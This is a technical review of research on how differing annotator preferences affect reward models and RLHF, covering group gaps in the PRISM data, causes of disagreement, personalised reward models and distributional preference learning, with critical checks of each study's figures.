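The two papers agree on the mathematics and differ mostly in emphasis. The practical lesson for developers is to collect comparisons of responses that the starting model writes. Developers who use an off-the-shelf reward model, as in the *Rufus-Air* recipe, can't control which responses were compared. Even a "best possible" result can lose 80% of the achievable utility when k = 10. These are worst cases, and real populations may come nowhere near them.

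**Guarantees for groups.** Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning, which trains on win rates without converting them to scores, meets the lower bound exactly. This guarantee covers the average over the whole population, so a group can still do badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends it to every group at once, including overlapping groups, with one comparison per person. The method needs each user's group memberships so that it can give different users different responses. Its distortion for a group approaches 1 if the members share a favourite response and the KL limit allows it, because strength of preference hardly matters when everyone wants the same thing.

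Brodkey and colleagues tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and held-out people's ratings to measure utility. For the group that fared worst, the best fixed choice was 1.28 times as good as the result of Nash learning on the whole population, 1.12 times as good as serving the four coffees at random, and 1.08 times as good as their own method. So training on the pooled comparisons raised average utility but left some groups worse off than they would have been with no training.

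### What more information per person adds

Asking each person a second question can reveal differences between people that one answer each cannot. Suppose people choose between y and z twice, and their two answers are independent given their preferences. If everyone is indifferent, 50% of people give the same answer both times. If half would gain 3 points from y and half would lose 3, 91% give the same answer both times, although y still wins half of all comparisons. Distinguishing these cases matters to a developer who would rather give everyone an acceptable response than please one half at the other's expense.

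Two answers about the same pair still can't distinguish the population where a minority loses 3 points from the one where a minority gains 3, because 71% of people give the same answer twice in both. A third answer would distinguish them, because 26% of people would choose y all three times if the minority loses and 31% would if it gains. Halpern and colleagues describe results that need fewer repeats because they assume that preferences have some structure across responses, such as linear utilities. Under mild conditions of this kind, two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of preferences, so a developer could maximise average utility or any other measure of welfare. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can achieve nearly the same.

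The developer has to use information about which answers came from the same person, which ordinary training discards. Gölz and colleagues show that even with two or more comparisons per person, their lower bound still applies to any method that rarely picks a response that loses to every other by majority vote. Ordinary training without a KL limit and Nash learning are both such methods. A response that loses every majority vote may still have the highest average utility if a few people need it badly.

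People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response time is evidence of preference strength. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to recover average utility from a single choice per anonymous person. It relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person's leaning moves randomly over time, with a steady drift equal to the difference in utility between the two options, until it reaches one of two boundaries that determine the choice. The model predicts the same choice probabilities as Bradley-Terry, and also predicts how long each choice takes.

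Their estimator counts a choice of y as +1 and a choice of z as −1, multiplies each by a weight that depends on the response time, and averages the results. They derive the only smooth weight that makes this average correct for any mix of preferences. Here is the calculation for the population in which 70% gain 1 point from y and 30% lose 3, with the boundaries set so that choices follow the earlier Bradley-Terry formula.

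| | Gain 1 (70%) | Lose 3 (30%) | Pool average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, relative to an indifferent person | 92% | 60% | 83% |
| Average vote | +0.46 | −0.91 | +0.05 |
| Average weight | 2.16 | 3.31 | |
| Average weighted vote | +1 | −3 | −0.2 |

The plain votes favour y, but the weighted votes favour z, which has the higher average utility. In tests on synthetic data and on real choices between rewards at different times, the estimator did about as well as a version that was given the boundaries in advance. A method that used only the choices stopped improving at a fixed error, however much data it had.

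The method assumes that everyone has the same boundaries, meaning that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. If they don't, a careful annotator who takes longer over everything would look indifferent, and a hasty one would seem to have strong preferences. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for differing boundaries and for the time people need to take in the options. Reading time is probably a bigger problem for chatbot responses than for choices between rewards, because reading two long answers can take minutes while deciding between them takes only seconds. The standard preference datasets don't record response times, so nobody can yet check this on the comparisons developers use to train reward models.

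## How much do rankings differ between real groups of annotators?

A change in the mix of annotators can reverse a ranking only if the groups disagree about which response is better. Most preference datasets can't be used to measure how often groups disagree, because they don't record who made each comparison. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each scored response to a participant's profile. Its 1,500 participants from 75 countries filled in a survey about their backgrounds, chatted with 21 language models and scored the responses, producing 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses. The UK and US samples match the census, but all the participants are English-speaking crowdworkers.

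### How well do reward models match each group?

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested nine reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on PRISM. They turned each participant's scores into pairs and measured how often the reward model ordered the two responses as the participant did. For each of nine personal attributes, they report the gap between the groups the reward model matched best and worst. The table summarises these gaps in percentage points.

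| Attribute | Smallest and largest gap | Average over the nine models | Models with a statistically significant difference | People in the smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 11.6 | 8 | 3 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 | 7.7 | 4 | 5 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 5.9 | 8 | 43 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 5.8 | 9 | 8 |
| Education | 2.5–6.0 | 4.4 | 2 | 3 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 | 3.7 | 8 | 95 |
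| Employment | 1.3–5.3 | 3.7 | 8 | 43 |
| Marital status | 2.0–7.3 | 3.6 | 7 | 21 |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 2.5 | 4 | 20 |

Religion has the largest gaps, but PRISM includes only 3 Sikhs, 5 Hindus and 6 followers of folk religions. Suppose people's agreement with a reward model varies with a standard deviation of 10 points for reasons unrelated to religion. The average for three people would typically be off by 10/√3 = 5.8 points, and the best and worst of the ten religious groups would differ by about 10 points by chance. The gap between the best and worst of the nine locations would be only about 3 points by chance, because each location has at least 43 people. So the location gaps are probably real, while much of the religion gap could be chance. Averaging over nine reward models doesn't help, because all nine were tested on the same few people. The significance tests also overstate the certainty,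 because they count response pairs and each person supplied many pairs.

These gaps don't show how often the groups disagree. Suppose a reward model orders 65 of 100 pairs as one group does and 60 as another does. The groups could disagree on as few as 5 pairs, if every pair the model gets wrong for the first group is also wrong for the second, or on as many as 75, if it gets no pair wrong for both.

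Li and colleagues suspect that the gaps come from the uneven spread of paid annotators across the world, but they can't check this because the training data don't record annotators' backgrounds. The training data do seem to matter, since two reward models built on the same Mistral language model but trained on different comparisons had location gaps of 8.1 and 5.1 points.

### How much of the gap does retraining close?

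Li and colleagues also had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions in at most 50 words, writing as a member of each group. A reward model scored answers written as a non-religious person −6.33 on average and those written as a Buddhist −7.23, the lowest of any religious group. The low score for Buddhists may partly reflect how GPT-4o portrays them.

Their repair method, FaRM, takes pairs of these role-played answers that the reward model scored very differently and trains the model to score both the same. A penalty discourages large changes to the model's parameters. The table shows results for two small reward models, including their accuracy on four kinds of standard test pairs.

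| | Gemma 2B, before | Gemma 2B, after | Llama 3.2 3B, before | Llama 3.2 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between groups, in points | 5.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Accuracy on chat | 94.4% | 88.8% | 91.6% | 81.8% |
| Accuracy on harder chat | 40.8% | 37.8% | 84.9% | 73.9% |
| Accuracy on safety | 49.9% | 45.4% | 92.7% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy on reasoning | 76.4% | 71.1% | 94.5% | 86.1% |

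FaRM closed a little over 40% of the gap between groups, and accuracy fell by an average of 4.6 points for Gemma and 8.6 for Llama. But a reward model can also narrow the gap by getting worse for everyone. If a model agrees with one group 65% of the time and another 60%, replacing 40% of its choices with coin flips lowers these figures to 59% and 56%, and the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3. Some of FaRM's effect may come from this, although Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for groups the reward model had matched poorly. They also tried several penalty strengths and reported the one that did best on the test data, which biases the result in FaRM's favor.

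### Comparing reward models with opinion surveys

Opinion surveys have much larger samples than PRISM. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) used 493 questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, with answers from 60 demographic groups. Yang had seven reward models score every answer option as if it were a chatbot's response. Yang then converted the scores into percentages, using the extended Bradley-Terry formula for choices among several responses, and compared them with the percentages of each group that picked each option, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

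The match depended mostly on the reward model. In a parallel test on PRISM, the match with all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the seven models tended to match the same groups well or poorly. On the Pew questions, the average Spearman correlation between their orderings of the groups was 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for supporters of different parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. People from the American South with less formal education were among the best matched, and people with extreme political views were among the worst.

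The measure may favour groups whose members disagree with each other. Suppose one group splits 55–45 between two options and another splits 90–10. A reward model that scores both options equally predicts 50–50, so its match is 0.95 with the first group and 0.60 with the second. This might explain why politically extreme groups came near the bottom for every model. The predicted percentages also depend on the gaps between scores, while best-of-n depends only on their order. All seven reward models date from 2023, so newer ones may match different groups.

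### When similar responses hide disagreement

Annotators can reveal a difference in values only if the responses they compare differ in those values. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If both responses are secular, annotators can't express this preference by choosing between them.

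*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Two responses reflected opposite ends of a scale of values, one was balanced, and one was a language model's default reply. The two main scales, taken from the World Values Survey, run from traditional to secular values and from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on personal autonomy.

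In every country, the most common position was near the middle of both scales, but many people favoured each combination of values. Twenty-one language models answered the same prompts, and a judge based on GPT-4o classified their responses. Almost all the English responses were secular and favoured autonomy, and only 41% of people had preferences within the range the models covered.

The researchers also sampled four responses at a time from each model, the usual way of producing responses for annotators to compare. On average, 15% of these sets included a traditional response and 30% included one that emphasised security. When the researchers told a model to write four responses that represent diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%. They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. More than 2,500 of its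 prompts have judgments from at least ten people each.

PRISM's responses came from ordinary sampling. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that four standard ways of adapting a language model to preferences struggled to learn these values from PRISM. The group gaps in PRISM may therefore be smaller than they would be with more varied responses. The survey's responses, by contrast, were written to differ in values, so the survey doesn't show how often ordinary requests raise such a choice. Because views vary widely within each country, a person's nationality also poorly predicts which response they would pick.

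### What do annotators disagree about?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreement about responses to ordinary chatbot requests, using two datasets of response pairs. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

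The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the disagreement was about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How technical the response is | 10% | 10% |
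| An unclear request that each response read differently | 20% | 22% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to refuse or comply | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers estimate that more than 75% of disagreements involve matters such as length, technical level or the meaning of an unclear request. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% to 24% of disagreements, because annotators may miss a mistake or weigh it differently. The two datasets probably differ on refusals because MultiPref includes prompts that test whether a chatbot will do something harmful.

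But these percentages don't put an upper limit on how much of the disagreement is noise. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses, without asking the annotators. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a careless click can look like a disagreement about length. The researchers' own labels agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers didn't compare demographic groups, so the categories show what individuals disagree about.

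### Why reward models miss a split vote

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They trained on either the majority's choice for each pair or every annotator's choice. On held-out pairs, they recorded the probability that the reward model gave to the response it preferred.

| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
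|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Annotators disagreed | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

The reward models were about as confident when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. This is expected with majority labels, since votes of 3–1 and 4–0 produce the same label. Training on every label should in principle help the models distinguish these cases, because a 3–1 vote fits a score gap of log 3 = 1.10 and a unanimous vote fits a larger one, but it lowered confidence by similar amounts on every kind of pair.

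One likely reason is that the reward model has to predict from the text alone which pairs will divide people, which is harder than predicting which response will win. A small score gap can also mean either that people are indifferent or that they are firmly split. Using the size of the gap to pick out divisive pairs worked slightly worse than guessing. Reward models that predicted both an average and a spread for each response did better, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, where guessing would score 0.5. That is still too weak to detect most split votes reliably.

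### Are the differences preferences at all?

These studies treat each judgement as a sign of what the annotator wants. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many judgements don't reflect what annotators want, and use sixty years of survey research to explain why.

Some answers are non-attitudes, given by people who have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question, asked at different times, were barely related. Other people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In a classic experiment, people chose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than when they read about the equivalent 10% death rate.

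Groups may also understand a question differently. A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in every group. For example, "helpful" may mean informative to one group and emotionally supportive to another. Suppose everyone agrees that response y is more informative and z more supportive. If 80% of the first group and 30% of the second call y more helpful, the 50-point gap looks like a difference in preferences, even though the groups agree about both responses. Asking separately about information and support would reveal the agreement. The groups may still want different responses when they ask for help, so clearer questions might not remove every difference.

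Asking people the same question twice can detect non-attitudes but not a failure of measurement invariance, because each group consistently interprets the question in its own way. To find such failures, survey researchers look for questions that people with the same underlying opinion answer differently depending on their group. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend these tests but don't run them on either of their datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms.

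In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a participant scored an identical exchange with the same language model more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. One person gave a simple reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as signs of confusion or inattention, and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion.

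The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the cases don't show how often people are consistent. They give two rates for similar pairs in PRISM, 20% in one count and 55% in another that covers many more pairs. The classification is also partly circular. They labelled a case a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't imagine a real preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk got that label. Participants also scored each response as part of a set, so the same greeting might get 50 beside a better reply and 100 beside a worse one. A person's scores can vary like this while their rankings stay the same.

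In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. An annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In an extreme case, an annotator rated two versions of a request to override a reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. In four other pairs, one prompt was clearly more harmful, but annotators rated it more than 15 points lower than the other in 7.9% of cases. These rates come from only seven pairs, so they may not apply to other topics. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

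### What happens when a developer removes inconsistent annotators?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent PluriHarms annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moves the average rating by 13 points. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the theme made no difference.

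The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The researchers also repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and checked whether most of each panel rated a prompt above 50. Panels of consistent annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent annotators did so on 11. Together these 28 prompts would be 18.6% of about 150, but filtering out inconsistent annotators may change only the first 17, or about 11%.

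The measure of inconsistency also has a problem. Suppose a theme has two dangerous prompts and two harmless ones. An annotator who rates all four at 90 looks consistent, while one who rates them 90, 90, 10 and 10 looks inconsistent, although the second annotator judged more carefully. This could explain why the "consistent" annotators were harsher. Filtering by this measure might remove people who notice the difference between a request for safety advice and a request for instructions.

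A difference in harshness matters when a developer labels prompts as harmful or harmless with a fixed cut-off. It matters less for pairwise comparisons, because an annotator who rates everything 13 points higher still puts every pair in the same order. So neither PluriHarms result shows that filtering would change a reward model's rankings. If the removed annotators prefer different responses, filtering shifts the annotator mix and can reverse a ranking if the mix crosses the tipping share. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting would produce a better reward model.

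They also tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, politics or personality predicts which annotators are inconsistent, and found almost no relationship. So differences between groups probably don't come from some groups answering more carelessly. Careless answers make real differences look smaller. If a fifth of the answers in every group are coin flips, a real difference of 20 points between two groups shrinks to 16.

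### Which judgements differ most between groups?

PRISM participants also reported how important various qualities of a response were to them and why they had chosen particular responses. Li and colleagues tested whether these answers differed between groups for each of the nine attributes. The table shows for how many attributes the difference was significant at the 5% level.

| Quality | Attributes with a difference in stated importance | Attributes with a difference in reasons for choices |
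|---|---|---|
| Values | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Safety | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Creativity | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Personalisation | 5 of 9 | Not tested |
| Diversity | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Fluency | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Factuality | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Helpfulness | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Groups differ most on whether a response fits their values, how safe it should be and how creative it is. They nearly agree on the importance of facts, fluency and helpfulness, except that views on helpfulness differ by gender in both columns. These tests show that differences exist but not how large they are.

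People can also agree that a quality such as helpfulness matters and still produce different rankings, because they may mean different things by it. Conversely, the strongest difference in stated importance was between genders on safety, yet the reward models matched men, women and non-binary people about equally well.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues' findings on refusals are consistent with this, since their annotators often disagreed about them. Length and format were also common causes of disagreement, but there is little evidence that groups differ on them, and these preferences may be mostly individual. A ranking learned from one annotator pool is therefore most likely to suit another when the responses differ in accuracy or fluency, and most likely to change when they differ in religious or political values, in what the chatbot refuses to do, or in creative style.

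## Does giving the reward model the missing context make its ranking stable?

A reward model that sees only the prompt and the response has to give everyone the same ranking, which can reverse when the mix of annotators changes. Making the missing context an input could prevent this. In the earlier example, one group prefers y to z 80% of the time and the other does so 30% of the time. With the group as an input, the reward model learns to score y 1.39 points above z for the first group and 0.85 points below z for the second. Changing the groups' shares then changes neither gap, as long as there are enough comparisons from each group.

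Developers can state the context in the prompt or learn it from the past choices of a person or group. They can also have one reward model for everyone predict a range of scores for each response, which shows where hidden context matters but not what that context is.

### Stating the context in the prompt

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits a reward model's error into two parts. Suppose a doctor asks about a medicine, and doctors value the technical answer 2 points more than the plain one. If the reward model is told that the reader is a doctor, it predicts a gap of 1.5 points. If it isn't told, it assumes the reader is a patient and predicts a gap of −1. The total error of 3 points consists of 0.5 from misjudging doctors and 2.5 from assuming the wrong reader. In general, the total error is at most the sum of these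 two parts. Stating the context can remove the second part, but only if the reward model responds to it.

To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of responses, each with two contexts that call for opposite choices. In one example, the prompt is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The response with nutritional facts is better for a student in a nutrition class, and the one about the pizza industry is better for a student preparing for a business competition. A reward model that doesn't see the context can't average better than 50% accuracy on these pairs.

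| Reward model | No context | One-sentence criterion | Description of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM, 7 billion parameters | 51% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on such pairs | 51% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

The test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, which favours the trained model. On another dataset, where the context was a standing instruction to the chatbot, the training raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%.

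Reward models also sometimes ignored the context. Pitis and colleagues took comparisons from a public chatbot arena and added an instruction to give bad responses higher ratings. A reward model that followed the instruction would usually pick the response that people had rejected. One model with 13 billion parameters picked people's original favourite 77% of the time without the instruction and 72% of the time with it. With the instruction, the specially trained model picked the original favourite 52% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo picked it 39% of the time.

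*RMGAP*, the test with four contrasting responses to each request, uses prompts that describe situations calling for different styles. Zhou and Li described style on five scales (formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure) with five levels each. Any two of the four styles for a request differ by at least eight levels in total, so one response could be casual and terse and another highly formal and verbose. Seven language models wrote the responses. A language model then read all four responses to a request and described a situation to suit each one. Each tailored prompt also has two paraphrases, making twelve prompts per request and 13,164 in total. Two more language models checked the results, and GPT-5.1 settled their disagreements.

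Qwen3-235B, a large general language model that ranked all four responses at once, had the highest accuracy, 49.27% against 25% by chance. Its ranking stayed the same across the three phrasings of a prompt only 16% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was almost as accurate, at 49.16%, and kept the same ranking 58% of the time. Consistency is only useful together with accuracy, because a reward model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent. Skywork's accuracy ranged from 56% on chat to 42% on reasoning, where Zhou and Li suspect that differences in style are harder to detect. The test covers only English and only style, so results may differ on real requests.

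*RMGAP* states the context in every prompt, but real users often leave it out. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 guess the context of real chatbot conversations from the prompt and the two responses, which raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which response the person had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9%. That figure is inflated because the guessed context can reveal the person's choice, but it suggests that much of the remaining error comes from not knowing the context.

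A prompt always leaves some context out. Suppose a prompt specifies a teenage reader, and 40% of 14-year-olds and 70% of 17-year-olds prefer response y to response z. With equal numbers of annotators of each age, y wins 55% of comparisons. If more than two-thirds of the annotators are 14, z wins most comparisons, so the ranking for teenagers can still reverse. More specific context reduces this problem but is harder to obtain. The trained model from Pitis and colleagues reached 98.5% with a criterion written for the prompt, but only 80.3% with a general profile of the user.

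### Learning which group a person belongs to

When a dataset doesn't record annotators' groups, researchers can infer them from the annotators' choices. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) start with one reward model for each group they expect to find. They assign each annotator to the model that best predicts that person's choices, retrain each model on its own annotators' comparisons, and repeat until the assignments stop changing.

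Inferring a person's group from their choices requires several comparisons per person. Suppose one group prefers formal responses 80% of the time and the other group prefers them 20% of the time. A single choice puts someone in the right group 80% of the time, and the majority of five choices does so 94% of the time.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 simulating 60 annotators, 30 from each of two groups with different preferences. By the fourth round, the method had grouped all 60 correctly. They also trained a single reward model on data that mixed the two groups in different proportions.

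| Ratio of the groups | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 10:1, the single reward model was worse than a coin flip for the smaller group.

Separate reward models don't settle what a single chatbot should say when the groups conflict. To resolve this, Chakraborty and colleagues train the language model at each step on the scores of whichever group is currently worst off. If the groups are correct, their relative sizes don't affect the result, because a group's size has no effect on whether it is worst off.

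They applied this to three pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's responses with the starting model's. The table shows how often the trained model won when judged by the preferences of the smaller group in the unbalanced data.

| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off group | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |
| Single reward model, ratio 1:1 | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
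| Single reward model, ratio 10:1 | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

The other group did about equally well under all three kinds of training. The improvement over the 10:1 model is large, but the 1:1 model is the fairer comparison because Chakraborty and colleagues describe finding the groups from evenly mixed annotators. The gains over the 1:1 model are 2 to 8 points, and with only 50 test prompts, chance could produce differences of that size.

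Finding the worst-off group also requires comparing scores between groups. Each group's scores include an arbitrary offset for each prompt, which can change which group appears worst off, just as it can change which of several reward models gives the lowest score. A developer therefore needs a common zero point, such as each group's average score for the starting model's responses. The choice of groups matters too, because a group of five people counts as much as a group of five million.

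*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses other ways to combine several people's reward models into one. It also proposes charging annotators in a way that makes reporting their true preferences their best strategy.

### Learning each person's preferences

A developer who can give different people different responses doesn't have to combine their preferences, but needs enough data about each person. Park and colleagues describe a trade-off between a reward model for each person, which has little data, and one for a group, which averages over differences within the group. Suppose someone prefers concise responses 80% of the time and their group does so 70% of the time. An estimate from five of this person's answers would typically be off by about 18 points, so the group's figure, which is off by 10, is more accurate.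 The individual estimate becomes more accurate after about 16 answers.

Sharing most of the reward model between people reduces the data needed. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, represent each person's reward model as a weighted sum of a few base reward functions, so only the weights are personal. During training, they fit the weights to a few of one person's comparisons and test them on that person's other comparisons. They then change the starting weights and the base functions so that the same fitting works better for the next person. People whose choices are hard to predict count for more in this training. In *P-GenRM* (2026), another personalised reward model, accuracy rose from 60% with one past comparison per person to 73% with three, and a fourth made no difference.

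The simplest way to give a reward model context about a person is to include their past comparisons in the prompt. To test whether reward models use these comparisons correctly, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, swapped the labels so that each rejected response appeared as the chosen one. The history then described someone with the opposite preferences, but 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. The models did use the history in some way, since including it raised training accuracy from 48% to 97% in one case. They may have relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the person had asked before.

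Wang and colleagues instead use each past comparison to temporarily adjust some of the reward model's weights. New responses then score higher if they resemble the one the person chose and lower if they resemble the rejected one. Swapping the labels exactly reverses this adjustment, so a prediction changes only if the adjustment outweighs the reward model's general preference. This happened in 78% of cases.

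The table compares the accuracy of four approaches, all starting from the same small language model (0.5 billion parameters), on three datasets of simulated users.

| Approach | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Cai and colleagues' method | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

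**Gains disappear with real people.** Simulated users follow fixed rules, which makes their preferences easier to learn. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) looked for similar gains in PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets of real people's choices. They split each person's reward model into a shared part and a personal part, then removed the personal part to see how much it contributed.

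The experiment used data from 200 people in Community Alignment, half of whom had at least 225 comparisons. The shared part was roughly 67% accurate, about 3 points higher than the original reward model. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points and made no reliable difference on PRISM. The result was the same for people with more than 200 comparisons, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the only explanation. For new people, learning a personal part from five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

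The method does work when there are strong personal preferences to find. With 60 simulated people who often wanted opposite things, one shared ranking was right 52% of the time, while a separate ranking for each person was right 91% of the time. Eldagla and colleagues also added artificial preferences to the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

These results cast doubt on claims of large gains. An earlier method's accuracy of about 98% came from a formatting error that added brackets and quotation marks only to the rejected responses. Correcting the error reduced its accuracy to about 59%. But the results don't show that real people have no stable individual preferences. Eldagla and colleagues used a fixed representation of each response from an existing Skywork reward model. That model had learned to predict shared preferences, so its representation may leave out features on which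 people differ.

*Personalized RewardBench*, which tests whether reward models prefer the response that meets a particular user's requirements, also suggests that personalisation is hard. Reward models trained for personalisation were right 49% to 68% of the time, depending on the method and subject. Some of these models need several questions per user, and the benchmark has only one, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 75.9% of the time and was given no information about the user. Giving ordinary reward models raw user profiles made them less accurate.

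Gemini's score may partly reflect general response quality, since human raters gave the chosen responses 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6. Gemini also wrote both responses in each pair.

A personalised reward model trained on only a few choices can also learn false preferences from inconsistent answers. Suppose someone doesn't care about length and chooses at random in three comparisons between a long and a short response. There is a 25% chance that they pick the long one every time or the short one every time, and the model would then learn a preference they don't have. This is a realistic concern, because some PRISM participants gave very different scores to identical exchanges. Checking the model against more of the same person's choices would reveal the mistake, but only if the person makes enough of them.

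### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), which gives each response a range of possible scores and doesn't need to know who made each comparison. It relies on divisive responses producing comparison results that no single score can fit. Suppose half of annotators would rate a response 9 and half would rate it 2, while everyone rates a second response 5 and a third response 7. The divisive response wins half of its comparisons with each of the other two, so a single score for it would have to equal both of theirs. But the third response always beats the second, so their scores can't be equal. A range of scores for the divisive response fits all three results.

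The main version of the method works as follows.

1. The reward model outputs an average score and a spread for each response.
2. The chance that response A beats response B is Φ((average of A − average of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²)), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below t. If A's average is 1 point higher and both spreads are 0.5, this chance is 92%. If both spreads are 2, it is 64%.
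3. Training adjusts the averages and spreads to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.
4. When using the reward model, a cautious developer ranks responses by a low point in their ranges. The researchers use the 1st percentile, which is the average minus 2.33 times the spread.

Suppose a harmful but informative answer has an average score of 2 and a spread of 2, and a refusal has an average of 1 and a spread of 0.3. The cautious ranking still puts the refusal first, because its 1st percentile is 0.30 and the harmful answer's is −2.65. A second version of DPL outputs a probability for each of several fixed score levels, so the score distribution can take any shape.

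Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, where an ordinary reward model had favoured the harmful response on a quarter of jailbreak prompts.

| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher on jailbreak prompts | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, ranked by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
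| Average and spread, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Reward models that predicted a range of scores but ranked by the average did worse than the ordinary one. With score levels, ranking by the 1st percentile nearly halved the failure rate but lowered helpfulness accuracy by 2 points.

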